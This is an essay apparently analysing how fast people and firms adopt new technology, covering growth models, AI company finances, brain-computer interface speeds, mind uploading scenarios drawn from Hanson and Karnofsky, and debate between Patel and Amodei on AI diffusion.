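Nelson and Phelps assumed that the technological frontier advances at the same rate however slowly people adopt new technology, and they called their models "excessively simple". In practice, inventors depend on users in several ways.

One way slow adoption can reduce the rate of progress is by limiting what developers learn, because they can learn some things only once people use a product. In a set of slides, Narayanan argues that AI has reached this point, since its developers have finished learning from the internet. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this view with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which researchers develop superintelligence in relative isolation inside a laboratory. Whether slow adoption reduces the rate of progress probably depends on the field. A mathematician can check a proof without any customers, and a programmer can test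 much of a program by running it, but a hospital's warning system still has to be tried on real wards. AI's software skills improved rapidly during 2026 while most businesses still did not use AI, which suggests that developers can make a lot of progress on problems where they can test solutions without customers.

Inventors also need tools. Engineers design new computer chips on computers that contain older ones, and a laboratory with outdated equipment will usually discover less. Nelson and Phelps left this out, but it can be added to their equation. Suppose inventors would push the frontier forward at 2.8% a year with the best tools, and their pace is proportional to A/T. With c at 5%, technology in use again settles at 71% of the frontier, and both grow at 2%. If some advance then makes inventors 25 times as productive, they could manage 70% a year with the best tools, but growth rises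 only to about 16% because their equipment is far behind the frontier. If c also rises tenfold, growth rises to about 39% and stays there.

With this feedback, slow adoption reduces the rate of progress, as the first premise requires. But in the example, inventors wait as long as everybody else for their tools, whereas laboratories can immediately use what they build for themselves. The feedback is strongest when a tool is so expensive that nobody will make it until thousands of customers are ready to buy.

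Customers also pay for research. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, estimate that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products while GPT-5 was its leading model, from August to December 2025. It spent about $4 billion on the computing needed to run them, which left a gross profit of $2 billion. In the four months before GPT-5's launch, it had spent about $5 billion on research and development.

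The shortfall did not stop the research, because investors covered it. Sevilla and colleagues compare OpenAI with Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. They add that the work on GPT-5 probably helped with later models too. Investors can therefore fund invention ahead of adoption for a long time, but they expect to get their money back. Axios (2026), in *Don't get used to cheap AI*, pointed out that for this to happen, customers' total spending has to keep rising even as the cost of AI falls. If firms are slow to find uses worth paying for, researchers could run short of money well before they run out of ideas.

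### Skills that expire

Faster invention can also make users worse at their jobs for a while. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), a worker becomes more productive by practising with a technology, but only up to that technology's limit. To go further, the worker has to switch to a better technology and lose some expertise, and loses more when the jump in technology is larger. The expected drop in output can stop the worker from ever switching.

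An engineer who finishes 100 designs a year with familiar software might finish only 80 in the first year with a new program, then 120 a year after that. The engineer breaks even after two years and gains from then on. If another program arrives every year, each 20% better than the last and just as hard to learn, an engineer who always switches will always be a beginner. Output still grows by 20% a year, but it remains a third below what an experienced user could produce with the current program. An engineer who takes up every second program does equally well in the odd years and 25% better in the even ones.

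People can cope with rapid change by skipping versions, as many already do with their phones. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, though, a longer jump destroys more expertise, which limits how much anyone can skip. The same difficulty separates the logistic model from the Nelson-Phelps model. Users who can jump any distance with little loss of expertise can pause between upgrades, but those who must learn every version in turn will fall behind once new versions appear faster than anyone can learn them.

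In this model, experts have the most skill to lose by switching, so an expert may keep the old technology while a beginner adopts the new one and eventually overtakes them. A later paper with almost the same title, *Learning-by-doing and the choice of technology*, found that this depends on patience. Workers who care enough about the future accept the temporary loss, switch more often and cannot be overtaken. The loss of skill is therefore less of a barrier for people with long horizons and secure incomes than for a small firm that has to meet a monthly payroll. Scientists also have to learn new technology, and a laboratory that has to relearn its instruments every few months will have less time for experiments.

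### Inventions replaced before they pay

Invention might also slow itself down by making earlier inventions worthless. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called the replacement of old technologies by new ones *creative destruction*, and Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt, in *Lessons from Schumpeterian Growth Theory*, set out a model of it. A firm that invents something earns monopoly profits until a rival produces something better. The value of the invention is:

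value = yearly profit / (interest rate + replacement rate)

Suppose an invention earns $100 million a year until a rival product replaces it, and the interest rate is 5%. If rivals replace such products at a rate of 10% a year, the invention lasts ten years on average and is worth about $667 million. If they replace them ten times as fast, it lasts one year on average and is worth about $95 million. A firm that had to spend $200 million to develop it would go ahead in the first case but not in the second.

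In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell said that growth is limited because new inventions have to come far enough apart for inventing to be worthwhile. He saw signs of this problem in the market for large language models, where companies spend heavily on a better model and users soon move to a competitor's. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months.

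The prospect of being replaced discourages research, but this effect limits itself. When inventions become unprofitable, firms do less research, so existing products last longer and research becomes worthwhile again. In the model Aghion and colleagues describe, better research methods raise total research and growth, and faster growth goes together with faster replacement. Some competition also encourages invention, because a firm level with its rivals can escape them by getting ahead. In data on British firms, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, which fits this account. Trammell himself thinks a shortage of research effort explains more about growth than the fear of replacement does.

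Early replacement discourages inventors most when invention speeds up but their customers' economy does not. If that whole economy sped up tenfold along with the rivals, the same invention would earn $1 billion a year and be worth about $950 million, even though it lasted only a year.

Firms' fear that their inventions will soon be replaced may change what they invent more than how much. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, modelled firms that combine existing ideas from neighbouring fields, which is easy, or from distant ones, which is riskier but pays more if it works. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, but it also helps competitors find them, so a radical invention has less time to earn back its cost. Under some conditions, firms try more distant combinations as AI begins to take over research tasks, then return to small improvements once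 it has taken over enough of them. Total knowledge may still grow faster then, because small improvements arrive so often, but in some simulations its growth slowed.

Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5%. The scientists may have moved towards subjects with plenty of data, where AI works best. This narrowing resembles the predicted retreat, but academic scientists seldom depend on the monopoly profits behind that prediction.

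## What linking brains to machines would change

If inventions arrive faster, people could try to keep up by learning faster. The least drastic technological proposal for this is to keep the biological brain and connect it to a computer.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks people have a "bandwidth problem". A computer can send a whole book in a fraction of a second, but its user can reply only as fast as they can type. According to Scientific American, Musk wants an interface that would let the brain communicate directly with a computer, without speech or writing. He hopes people could then work closely enough with artificial intelligence to keep up with it.

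Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, defined merging more loosely in a 2017 blog post called *The Merge*. He counted a close friendship with a chatbot as well as electrodes in the brain. Altman thought some kind of merger was probably the best outcome, because humans and machines would otherwise come into conflict. In Kurzweil's version, which is the most ambitious, the machine part of a person's mind would keep growing until it did most of the thinking.

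Musk's proposal would speed up communication between a person and a machine, while Kurzweil's would have the machine think on the person's behalf. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns communication.

### How an interface works

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, or spikes. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the brain to read these spikes. Vance's magazine article *The Merge* describes the operation on Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the motor cortex, a region that controls movement.

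A computer cannot use the spikes until a program called a decoder translates them. Researchers ask the user to attempt known words or movements, record the spikes that go with each, and train the decoder to match the two. The user can then attempt something new, watch the result on a screen and correct it. A decoder trained on one brain does not automatically work on another, and Duke University School of Medicine's *A new path for brain-to-speech tech* describes the need to collect data from each patient as a major barrier to wide use.

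Signals can also travel from machine to brain. Small currents through the electrodes make nearby neurons fire, which the user may feel as a touch. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of artificial touch improved a person's control of a robotic arm.

### Signals out, signals in and decisions

An interface that carries more signals does not necessarily help its user do more. Signals leave and enter the brain at different speeds, and the person learns and makes decisions at yet another speed.

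Researchers measure all three in *bits*. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 32 targets on a screen takes five bits, because five such questions can identify any one of them.

*World's fastest brain-computer interface*, a 2019 paper, reports an experiment in which a program extracted an average of 701 bits a minute from electrodes on the scalp, but participants could use only 183 of them to control anything. The program extracted more than three times as much information from the best participant as from the worst, yet the best achieved only about a third more control. Much of this is explained by the task, in which participants chose one of 32 targets every second and a half, which limited them to 200 bits a minute. Better software could raise that limit, but only if users could choose faster or among more options.

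A healthy person's senses already deliver far more information than the person can use. *Vision* (2025) estimates that the eye sends the brain about a megabyte every second, enough for a book, and that people recognise about 40 bits of it, enough for a short sentence. An implant that doubled this input would not help much unless it also improved how the brain processes it.

### Ten bits a second

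The speed of decisions matters more for adoption than the other two. Zheng and Meister (2024) put it at about 10 bits a second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They asked how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that mattered to the task.

A skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute presses about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text.

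Finger speed does not seem to limit the typist. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits, or about 12 a second, almost without moving. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second.

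The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's own list includes 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 39 for speech. Some of the spread depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) gives about 39 bits a second for speech if they count sounds, but about 13 if they count words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues estimated a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second, using a laboratory task that varied how uncertain the pictures were and how briefly people saw them. All these rates are far below the billion bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for the senses.

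The main objection concerns movements that people make without thinking. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but thought that activities such as walking might involve much higher rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, argue that the unconscious control of movement carries most of a person's information. The implant company Paradromics calculated that even a crude description of posture takes about 465 bits a second, if each of 14 joints can be in any of ten positions and the description changes ten times a second.

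That objection matters a great deal to the designer of a prosthetic leg but less to a hospital manager comparing two software suppliers, because the comparison takes deliberate thought, and Sauerbrei accepts that the limit applies there.

Musk could reply that thoughts form in the brain faster than people can speak them. Jiang accepts that this is possible, since all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies, and nobody has measured a faster inner stream of thought. Zheng and Meister call the feeling of having one the "Musk illusion". They think people mistake the many thoughts they could have in the next second for thoughts they are having all at once.

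Bits are also a poor measure of how much thinking a decision took. A yes to building a new factory is one bit, even if the directors argued about it for a year. A faster link would save them perhaps a second in sending that answer.

### What implants could do by the end of 2026

The best evidence of what an implant can do in daily life comes from a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface for speech*, published in June 2026, reports that he used one at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He talked with family and friends, controlled his computer and kept a full-time job.

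In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the decoder got more than 99% of them right, from a vocabulary of 125,000. In ordinary use he rated 92% of the decoded sentences as at least mostly correct, which suggests that everyday speech was harder to decode than the test sentences. He produced nearly two million words at an average of 56 a minute, which would have taken about 580 hours, or 15% of the time he used the system. For most of the other 85% he was presumably reading, listening, thinking or moving the cursor, and a faster speech decoder would not have shortened that time.

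Other implants have been faster. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*, a review, reports speeds of 62 and 78 words a minute, though the faster system had a vocabulary of only 1,024 words. The last column of the table converts each speed using Zheng and Meister's rule for typing, at five characters per word and one bit per character.

| Way of communicating | Words a minute | Bits a second |
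|---|---|---|
| Typing on a phone | 36 | 3 |
| Speech implant at home | 56 | 5 |
| Speech implant, 125,000-word vocabulary | 62 | 5 |
| Speech implant, 1,024-word vocabulary | 78 | 6.5 at most |
| Skilled typing | 120 | 10 |
| Conversation | 160 | 13 |

The speech implants in the table are an enormous improvement for somebody who cannot move or speak clearly, but a skilled typist would be slower with any of these implants than with a keyboard. Devices that don't require surgery perform even worse. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people pointing at targets managed about 5 to 6 bits a second with a mouse and less than 0.5 with the brain-computer interface.

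Few people have implants, and those who do are taking part in research. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that its first participant, a woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone as part of an early feasibility study. Neuralink said in November that it had worked with more than 30 participants and that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which a company needs before it can apply to sell a device. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission for the trial does not mean the implant has been approved.

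### The forecast that brain links would match speech by 2020

Some believers in the singularity had expected faster progress. Nordmann (2008) described their reasoning in *Singular Simplicity* to attack it. In 2002, people could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. By 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. The believers argued that if progress continued at this rate, brain communication would be as fast as speech by 2020.

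The result depends heavily on what "at this rate" means. If the speed had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, interfaces would have matched the speed of conversation around 2013. If it had kept rising by the same number of bits each year, users in 2020 would have produced about four words a minute.

The forecast failed, since even the fastest speech implant in the review was less than half as fast as conversation. Still, going from one word a minute to more than 60 is a lot of progress, and Nordmann did not foresee how engineers would achieve it. Before 2020, users mostly moved a cursor or clicked to pick out letters. Later systems decoded attempted speech from the part of the motor cortex that controls the face and mouth.

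Nordmann, a philosopher, objected that sending bits from the brain took so much concentration that it was far more tedious than talking. But one man used his implant almost daily for two years and held a job with it, which is good evidence that this was a problem with early devices and not a permanent limit. Nordmann also thought that a true link to the mind would require far more knowledge of how thoughts correspond to events in the brain. The engineers avoided that problem by decoding the movements of speech instead of the thoughts behind them. Such an implant still can't produce words until its user decides what to say.

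Jiang expects a similar delay even if future decoders can reach further into the brain. A person preparing a sentence may consider several words and reject most, and a decoder might detect them all. Someone replying to an angry customer would not want the first draft sent, so the user has to approve what goes out. As decoders improve, approval takes up a larger share of the time.

### Putting knowledge into a brain

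Adopters need to take in knowledge more than they need to send it out. Suppose a new program comes with a 50,000-word manual. By the one-bit rule, it contains about 250,000 bits, which would take seven hours to absorb at 10 bits a second, or an hour and a half at the fastest reading speed on Zheng and Meister's list. Most people need much longer than that to become good at using a complicated program. An implant that delivered the manual instantly would save them at most seven hours, unless it also gave them an understanding of the program.

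Jiang doubts that an implant could deliver a physical skill ready-made. A pianist's skill depends on the size and strength of their hands, and on years of hearing mistakes and correcting them. The same pattern of brain activity would not fit another person's fingers. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving better feedback or by encouraging useful changes in the brain, but the learner would still have to practise.

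This is an argument rather than a trial result, and it covers only physical skills. Jiang deliberately leaves open whether an interface could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain, which is what someone learning new software would want most. The speech and cursor results don't help answer that question either, because they measure communication, not learning.

### Which parts of adoption a link could speed up

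In a hospital that is adopting software to predict sepsis, a brain-machine link would help staff most with learning to use it. A nurse could ask why the program had raised a warning and get an answer without leaving the patient. But the link would not bring real cases, the regulator's trial or the next budget any sooner. It might shorten planning meetings slightly if people could share drafts faster, though they would still have to agree on one.

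Suppose, generously, that learning explains the whole adoption lag, and that people spend a fifth of their learning time typing, clicking and waiting for words to appear. A perfect link between brain and machine would remove that fifth and make adoption 25% faster. In the Nelson-Phelps model with the earlier figures, technology in use would settle at 76% of the frontier instead of 71%. If the links also sped up invention by 25%, it would settle at 71% again.

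People would also have to adopt the link itself, which is unusually hard. Nearly three years after Arbaugh's operation, Neuralink was still adding an average of about one participant a month. That pace reflects the caution of early trials and would rise after approval, but every user would still need surgery. Arbaugh understood that the first implant would be the worst the company ever made. Engineers can improve a decoder in software, but anyone who wants better electrodes may need another operation.

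Kurzweil's version avoids some of these difficulties. If the machine understood the new tool and ran it, the person would only have to choose goals, and 10 bits a second may be plenty for that. The head of a large company already directs thousands of people with a few sentences a day. Delegating this much could shorten the learning step far more than any increase in typing speed.

However, the director does it without an implant, and a person can delegate to an AI by talking to it. The benefit would come from the AI's ability, as in Altman's friendship with a chatbot, and an implant would add only a little speed. Someone who approves work without understanding it has also not kept up in the sense that Musk and Kurzweil intended. If they insist on understanding it first, they still have to learn at the old pace.

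### Hanson's doubt about enhancement

In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a contribution to a 1998 discussion, Robin Hanson doubted that making people smarter would lead to runaway progress even if it worked. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain is harder. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of extra schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve quickly at first and then more slowly, following a power law. For example, if each doubling of experience cuts the time for a task by a fifth, a worker needs nearly nine times the original experience to halve the time, and about 74 times the original to halve it again.

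Hanson added that average IQ scores had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had been making engineers much more capable for decades, yet computer chips had not improved any faster, because they had become harder to design. On this view, an enhancement that cuts the time needed for certain tasks would raise output once but would not permanently raise the growth rate.

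These examples are analogies, and none involved changing the brain directly. An implant that enlarged a person's memory might make a new set of easy gains possible. But the communication results fit Hanson's pattern quite well. The gains are largest for people who have lost speech and movement to illness, while people with working hands already got most of the benefit from the keyboard.

Hanson was arguing against an explosion of intelligence, and people need less than that to keep up. But if invention kept accelerating, a single enhancement would not be enough for long. In the logistic model, people would start to fall behind again once the frontier's growth rate exceeded their improved rate of catching up. They would then need another enhancement, which would be harder to achieve than the first if Hanson is right.

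## What uploading would change about learning and adoption

If uploads work, behave as the original people would, and run on computers that employers can afford, they could take up new technology faster than those people without being any cleverer. Computers can copy a program, run it faster, save and reload it, or start a version that runs for an hour and then stops. They could do the same with an uploaded mind, because it would be a program.

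An upload's *speed-up* is how many times faster than a biological brain it runs. *Subjective time* is time as a mind lives through it, and equals calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. With a 100-fold speed-up, an upload would live through 100 hours between noon and one o'clock. In the talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) assumed that the cost of running an upload would rise roughly in line with its speed, up to perhaps ten million times human speed. An hour of subjective time would then cost about the same at any speed, and an employer in a hurry would pay little extra. Nobody has run an upload, so Hanson's assumption is a guess about future computers.

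### A thousand workers and one new tool

Suppose a company wants a thousand workers to use a new design program, and each needs 200 hours to learn it. If they all train at once, the company loses five working weeks from each of them, or 200,000 hours in total.

An upload with a 100-fold speed-up could do its 200 hours of study in two calendar hours if it didn't sleep. With evenings and weekends off, the five weeks would take a little over eight calendar hours. The company could then copy the upload a thousand times, and every copy would know the program. As Hanson pointed out in 1994, nobody has to raise such copies or train them in a profession, so they can start work immediately.

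All the time saved comes from running the upload faster. An upload running at ordinary speed would need five weeks, as long as a thousand people learning at the same time. Copying saves labour because only one worker has to learn. Training takes 200 hours of work rather than 200,000, and everyone else can carry on with the old program until the copies are ready.

Cheaper training would make more tools worth learning. Suppose an hour of work costs $50 and a new program takes 200 hours to learn. The program would save the company $3 million a year for two years, until something better replaced it. Training a thousand people would cost $10 million and save $6 million, so the company would be right to skip the program. Training one upload and copying it would cost $10,000 in training. Copying would help with skills that become obsolete before they repay the cost of training each worker separately.

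But the copies would know only what the trained upload knew. If each of the thousand workers looks after different customers, a company that replaces them all with copies of one would lose what the other 999 knew about their customers. The company could not merge the workers' minds, at least at first. Hanson assumes in his talk that nobody could merge copies once their experiences had diverged, and in 1994 he expected merging to become possible only after scientists understood the brain well enough to end the upload era. The company could instead put a thousand different uploads through the course at high speed. They would finish in two hours and keep their knowledge of the customers, but the training would cost $10 million again.

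Copying is therefore most useful where workers are interchangeable. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), which discusses Hanson's later book on uploads, imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one excellent programmer. Hanson thought contract law might suit copies too, partly because a large family of identical lawyers could build a reputation. He expected such a family to struggle in creative trades because its members would think alike.

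### Saving a mind before it changes

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that uploads could afford to save a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. An expert who feared losing old skills by switching to a new tool could save a copy first. If the tool proved unsatisfactory, the employer could restore that copy and lose only the hours of training. The restored expert would not remember the trial, so someone would have to explain why it had failed.

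Employers could also train many copies of a worker and keep only the best. In the 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky suggests that a "digital person", his term for a software mind such as an upload, could learn a skill this way by making hundreds of copies and having each try a different approach. If each attempt had a 1% chance of going exceptionally well, 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one such success. They would take 60,000 hours of study, less than a third of what a thousand ordinary trainees need. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, but copies of the same person would probably all misunderstand the same parts of the material.

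Karnofsky also expects copies to make experiments on people much more informative. Someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years and then compare the two lives. A company could test a new tool by copying a whole team and giving the tool to only one of the two teams. In an ordinary firm, it can take years to tell a slow success from a failure. With a 100-fold speed-up, the two teams could work through a year in less than four days. They would have to practise on invented customers, because real customers would not place a year's orders in that time.

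Saved copies might also help with mental ageing. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that uploads could no longer compete after a few subjective centuries. An upload running at a 100-fold speed-up would experience a century every calendar year. An employer could replace it with a younger copy from the archive, but that copy would know nothing of what had happened since it was saved. The employer would gain a faster learner but lose knowledge of the job, much as when replacing older human staff with younger people.

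### Workers who last an afternoon

Most of the uploads in *The Age of Em* are short-lived copies, which Hanson calls "spurs". A worker makes one at the start of the day, and when its task is done it either stops or retires to run at a very slow speed, which costs little. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a hospital that saves a copy of a surgeon after one good night's sleep. Whenever the running copy gets tired, it finishes its operation and a rested copy takes over, so the hospital never has to pay for another night's sleep.

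Short-lived copies could make it easier to find new tools. A busy manager might never look for a better program, but an uploaded manager could have fifty copies each try a different one for an afternoon and report back. The cautious farmer in Nelson and Phelps's account waited to adopt a method until a friend had succeeded with it. An upload could get that evidence from its own copies, unless the trial depended on outside conditions such as the weather.

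Mastering a tool, though, takes practice. Hanson estimates that spurs would cut costs to a half or a third, but their employers would give up the chance to learn from the work. In his talk he describes a plumber who makes a thousand copies every morning. Each does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. Suppose customers have just started buying a new kind of boiler. The copies would repair a thousand of them by lunchtime, but the next morning the plumber would remember only one repair. A human plumber who repaired four a day would take most of a year to reach a thousand, but would learn from all of them. The copies could leave notes for one another, but a lot of what a good plumber knows is hard to write down.

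### Reorganising a company

Firms took decades to benefit from electricity and computers largely because they had to reorganise, and uploads might be better at that. Hanson considers a firm of 341 people in which every manager has four subordinates. The top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings trying to understand what the others are doing. One upload running 21 times faster could do all their jobs without those meetings. Similarly, an uploaded programmer could plan a large piece of software, then split into several copies that write the parts, all starting with the same idea of what they are building. One copy could stay on to test the whole.

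A company could also copy a team that had already worked out how to use a new technology. Hanson suggested copying teams of uploads in 1994, and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* describes a company copying whole teams of AI workers, rather than uploads, to work on a thousand projects. If uploads had run the first well-arranged electric factory, copies of them could have run others.

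Copying a company's best team would partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better technology does not remove organisational barriers. It would help within that company, or wherever the company was willing to sell copies. But firms might prefer to keep such teams from their competitors. Slate Star Codex also argues that it is dangerous to assume, as Hanson often does, that competition will push people towards the most efficient institutions. Companies already have many inefficient habits that they could fix without uploading anyone.

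### Slow colleagues

In his 1994 essay, Hanson described two limits on the benefits of running uploads fast. Fast uploads might quickly master the books for a new job, but people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues, and at first most of those colleagues would be ordinary humans. Most of the physical processes that uploads managed would also run at a pace that suited humans, so a very high speed might not be worth the cost of the hardware.

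Suppose the 200 hours of training consist of 50 hours of reading and 150 hours of working alongside human colleagues. A 100-fold speed-up cuts the reading to half an hour but doesn't shorten the work with colleagues, so the training falls from five weeks to a little under four. It would fall to two hours if all of it could be sped up. If the upload stayed at full speed throughout, it would wait more than eight subjective hours for a colleague who took five minutes to answer a question. Hanson expected uploads that dealt with humans to run at human speed.

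High speed becomes worthwhile when a whole community shares it. If everyone in an office runs 100 times faster than a human, the answer to that question arrives after three seconds of calendar time, and the whole course fits into two hours. The first fast upload in an office of humans gains very little from its speed, so fast communities might be slow to form. Copying becomes valuable well before speed does, because the first upload could still learn from human colleagues for four weeks and then be copied to produce a thousand trained workers.

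Hanson also gave two reasons why uploads might want less new technology than people do. First, computers would seem slower to fast uploads, and so less useful. To an upload running 100 times faster than a human, a program that loads in one second would seem to take 100 seconds. Second, copying uploads would push down wages, and employers have less reason to buy labour-saving tools when labour is cheap. A program that costs $1,000 and saves 100 hours of work is worth buying if an hour of labour costs $50, but not if it costs $5. Uploads might therefore often decline to adopt new tools, even if they could learn any of them within hours.

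### Contracts, equipment, approvals and partners

The company with the new design program could have a thousand trained copies by the end of the day. But it could not use the program until the lawyers had agreed a contract, the extra equipment had arrived, the security team had approved the program and the company's partners could open the files it produced. If all of this takes 15 weeks and the company begins training afterwards, uploads would cut the wait from 20 weeks to 15. If the company would have trained its staff during those 15 weeks anyway, uploads would not bring the starting date forward, though the training would still be much cheaper.

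| Step in adoption | What uploads could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of the tool | Send short-lived copies to try many tools | Very little |
| Learning it | Train one mind at high speed and copy it | Real cases, and lessons from slow colleagues |
| Buying what it needs | Compare offers and draft a contract in minutes | The supplier's reply, and delivery of equipment |
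| Redesigning work | Test arrangements on saved teams and copy the best | Trials with real customers or patients |
| Getting approval | Prepare the application overnight | The regulator's review, and any trial it requires |
| Waiting for partners | Very little, if the partners are human | The partners' own decisions and changes |

In the Nelson-Phelps model, the benefit of uploading depends heavily on how much of the delay has causes other than learning. With the frontier growing at 50% a year, technology in use settled at 9% of the frontier. If learning caused the entire delay, a 100-fold speed-up would let users close the gap 100 times as fast and settle at 91%. If learning caused half the delay and uploads removed that half completely, users would close the gap twice as fast and settle at 17%. Even a million-fold speed-up in learning would not raise them above 17%. Under the logistic pattern,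 they would still fall further behind the frontier every year.

### How many people would have to volunteer

Uploading is itself a technology that people would have to adopt, and the early method would probably involve slicing up their brains. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky imagines that the first customers are rich and adventurous. As the price falls, others follow, including people with terminal illnesses. Later, people go digital because their families have, or because an employer wants them to run at the same speed as their digital colleagues. New technologies commonly spread this way, and the process could take decades.

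Copying uploads offers a way round the slow pace of human adoption. Hanson wrote in 1994 that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job if scanning was expensive, or if computers were cheap enough to run even the earliest uploads very fast. He later told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that most uploads would descend from a few hundred people. In the scenario of *The Age of Em*, almost all wages have fallen close to the cost of running an upload by the time companies have scanned about 1,000 people and found about as many useful ways to adjust their minds.

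These numbers are guesses about how many people it takes to cover the talents an economy needs, but even the largest is only about one person in eight million. A tractor company had to persuade a farmer to buy each tractor it put to work, whereas an upload company might persuade a thousand people once and then produce as many workers as it could find computers for. Everyone else could keep adopting technology at their own pace, but they would do a shrinking share of the world's work.

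Governments might not allow this. Hanson expected voters to react strongly against competition from "machine-people", and thought some countries might ban uploads or restrict copying. He argued that a ban would only delay uploading unless nearly every country joined it, and in his later book he added that controlling copies would require strong surveillance. He also thought that delay would make the change more sudden and give the first few uploads a bigger advantage, because computers would keep getting cheaper. He preferred to tax uploads to compensate those who lost out.

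A milder law could be as important as a ban. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky imagines regulators who give uploads full legal rights. Every new upload needs a prepaid contract with a server company to keep it running until at least 100 years after its original's birth, and copies need a similar guarantee. If the rule applied in full to copies, a company that copied a 40-year-old worker a thousand times would have to pay for 60,000 years of running time. At $10,000 a year, that would cost $600 million, to save $10 million on training. Even a copy needed for an afternoon would require a 60-year contract. Karnofsky made up these rules for a story and did not predict them, but anything similar would make Hanson's short-lived workers hard to employ.

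The copies might also refuse to cooperate. In Karnofsky's other sketch, somebody makes a temporary copy to help with a report. The copy wakes up in a hotel room and objects that it wanted to have a helper, not to be one. It can do the work and then retire at slow speed, or insist on staying, like an identical twin, but then neither of them may ever make a temporary copy again. People might also refuse to be scanned for fear of theft. Hanson warned that an upload who lost one copy to pirates could end up with millions of copies working as slaves.

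Hanson argued that selection would overcome reluctance, because investors would lend money to the few capable people most willing to be copied and to work for low wages, and their copies would soon outnumber the rest. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A reviewer on Econlib (2016) asked why employers with so much choice would not pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life.

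Such workers would solve the problem of refusal, but they might not be good at adopting technology, because someone who follows instructions for a thousand lifetimes won't necessarily notice when a new tool would make half the work unnecessary.

### Whether slow adoption is an excuse

Companies can already buy AI software that does some of a worker's job, and their experience with it hints at how quickly they might adopt uploads. Patel argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that blaming slow diffusion for AI's limited use is "cope", an excuse for what AI cannot do. If AI systems were really like humans on a server, he wrote, firms would hire them more easily than people. A new AI worker could read all of a company's messages in minutes and share what other copies had learned. Firms would also avoid the risk of hiring a person, because another copy of a good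 AI would be as good as the first. Patel quoted the researcher Steven Byrnes, who said that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately and that a sufficiently human-like AI could do so too.

In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel put this to Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei replied that diffusion was a real obstacle and gave the example of Claude Code, a tool Anthropic sells that writes software. An individual programmer can start using it straight away, but a large firm has to take it through legal, security and compliance checks and set it up for everyone. The firm's leaders have to be convinced that the tool is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain it to managers two levels below and plan how 3,000 programmers will start using it.

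Amodei still thought adoption was fast by historical standards. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and some customers were relaxing their usual purchasing rules. He described this as "fast adoption, but not infinitely fast". Even after AI reached the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center", he thought it might take a year or two, or conceivably five, for revenue to reach trillions of dollars.

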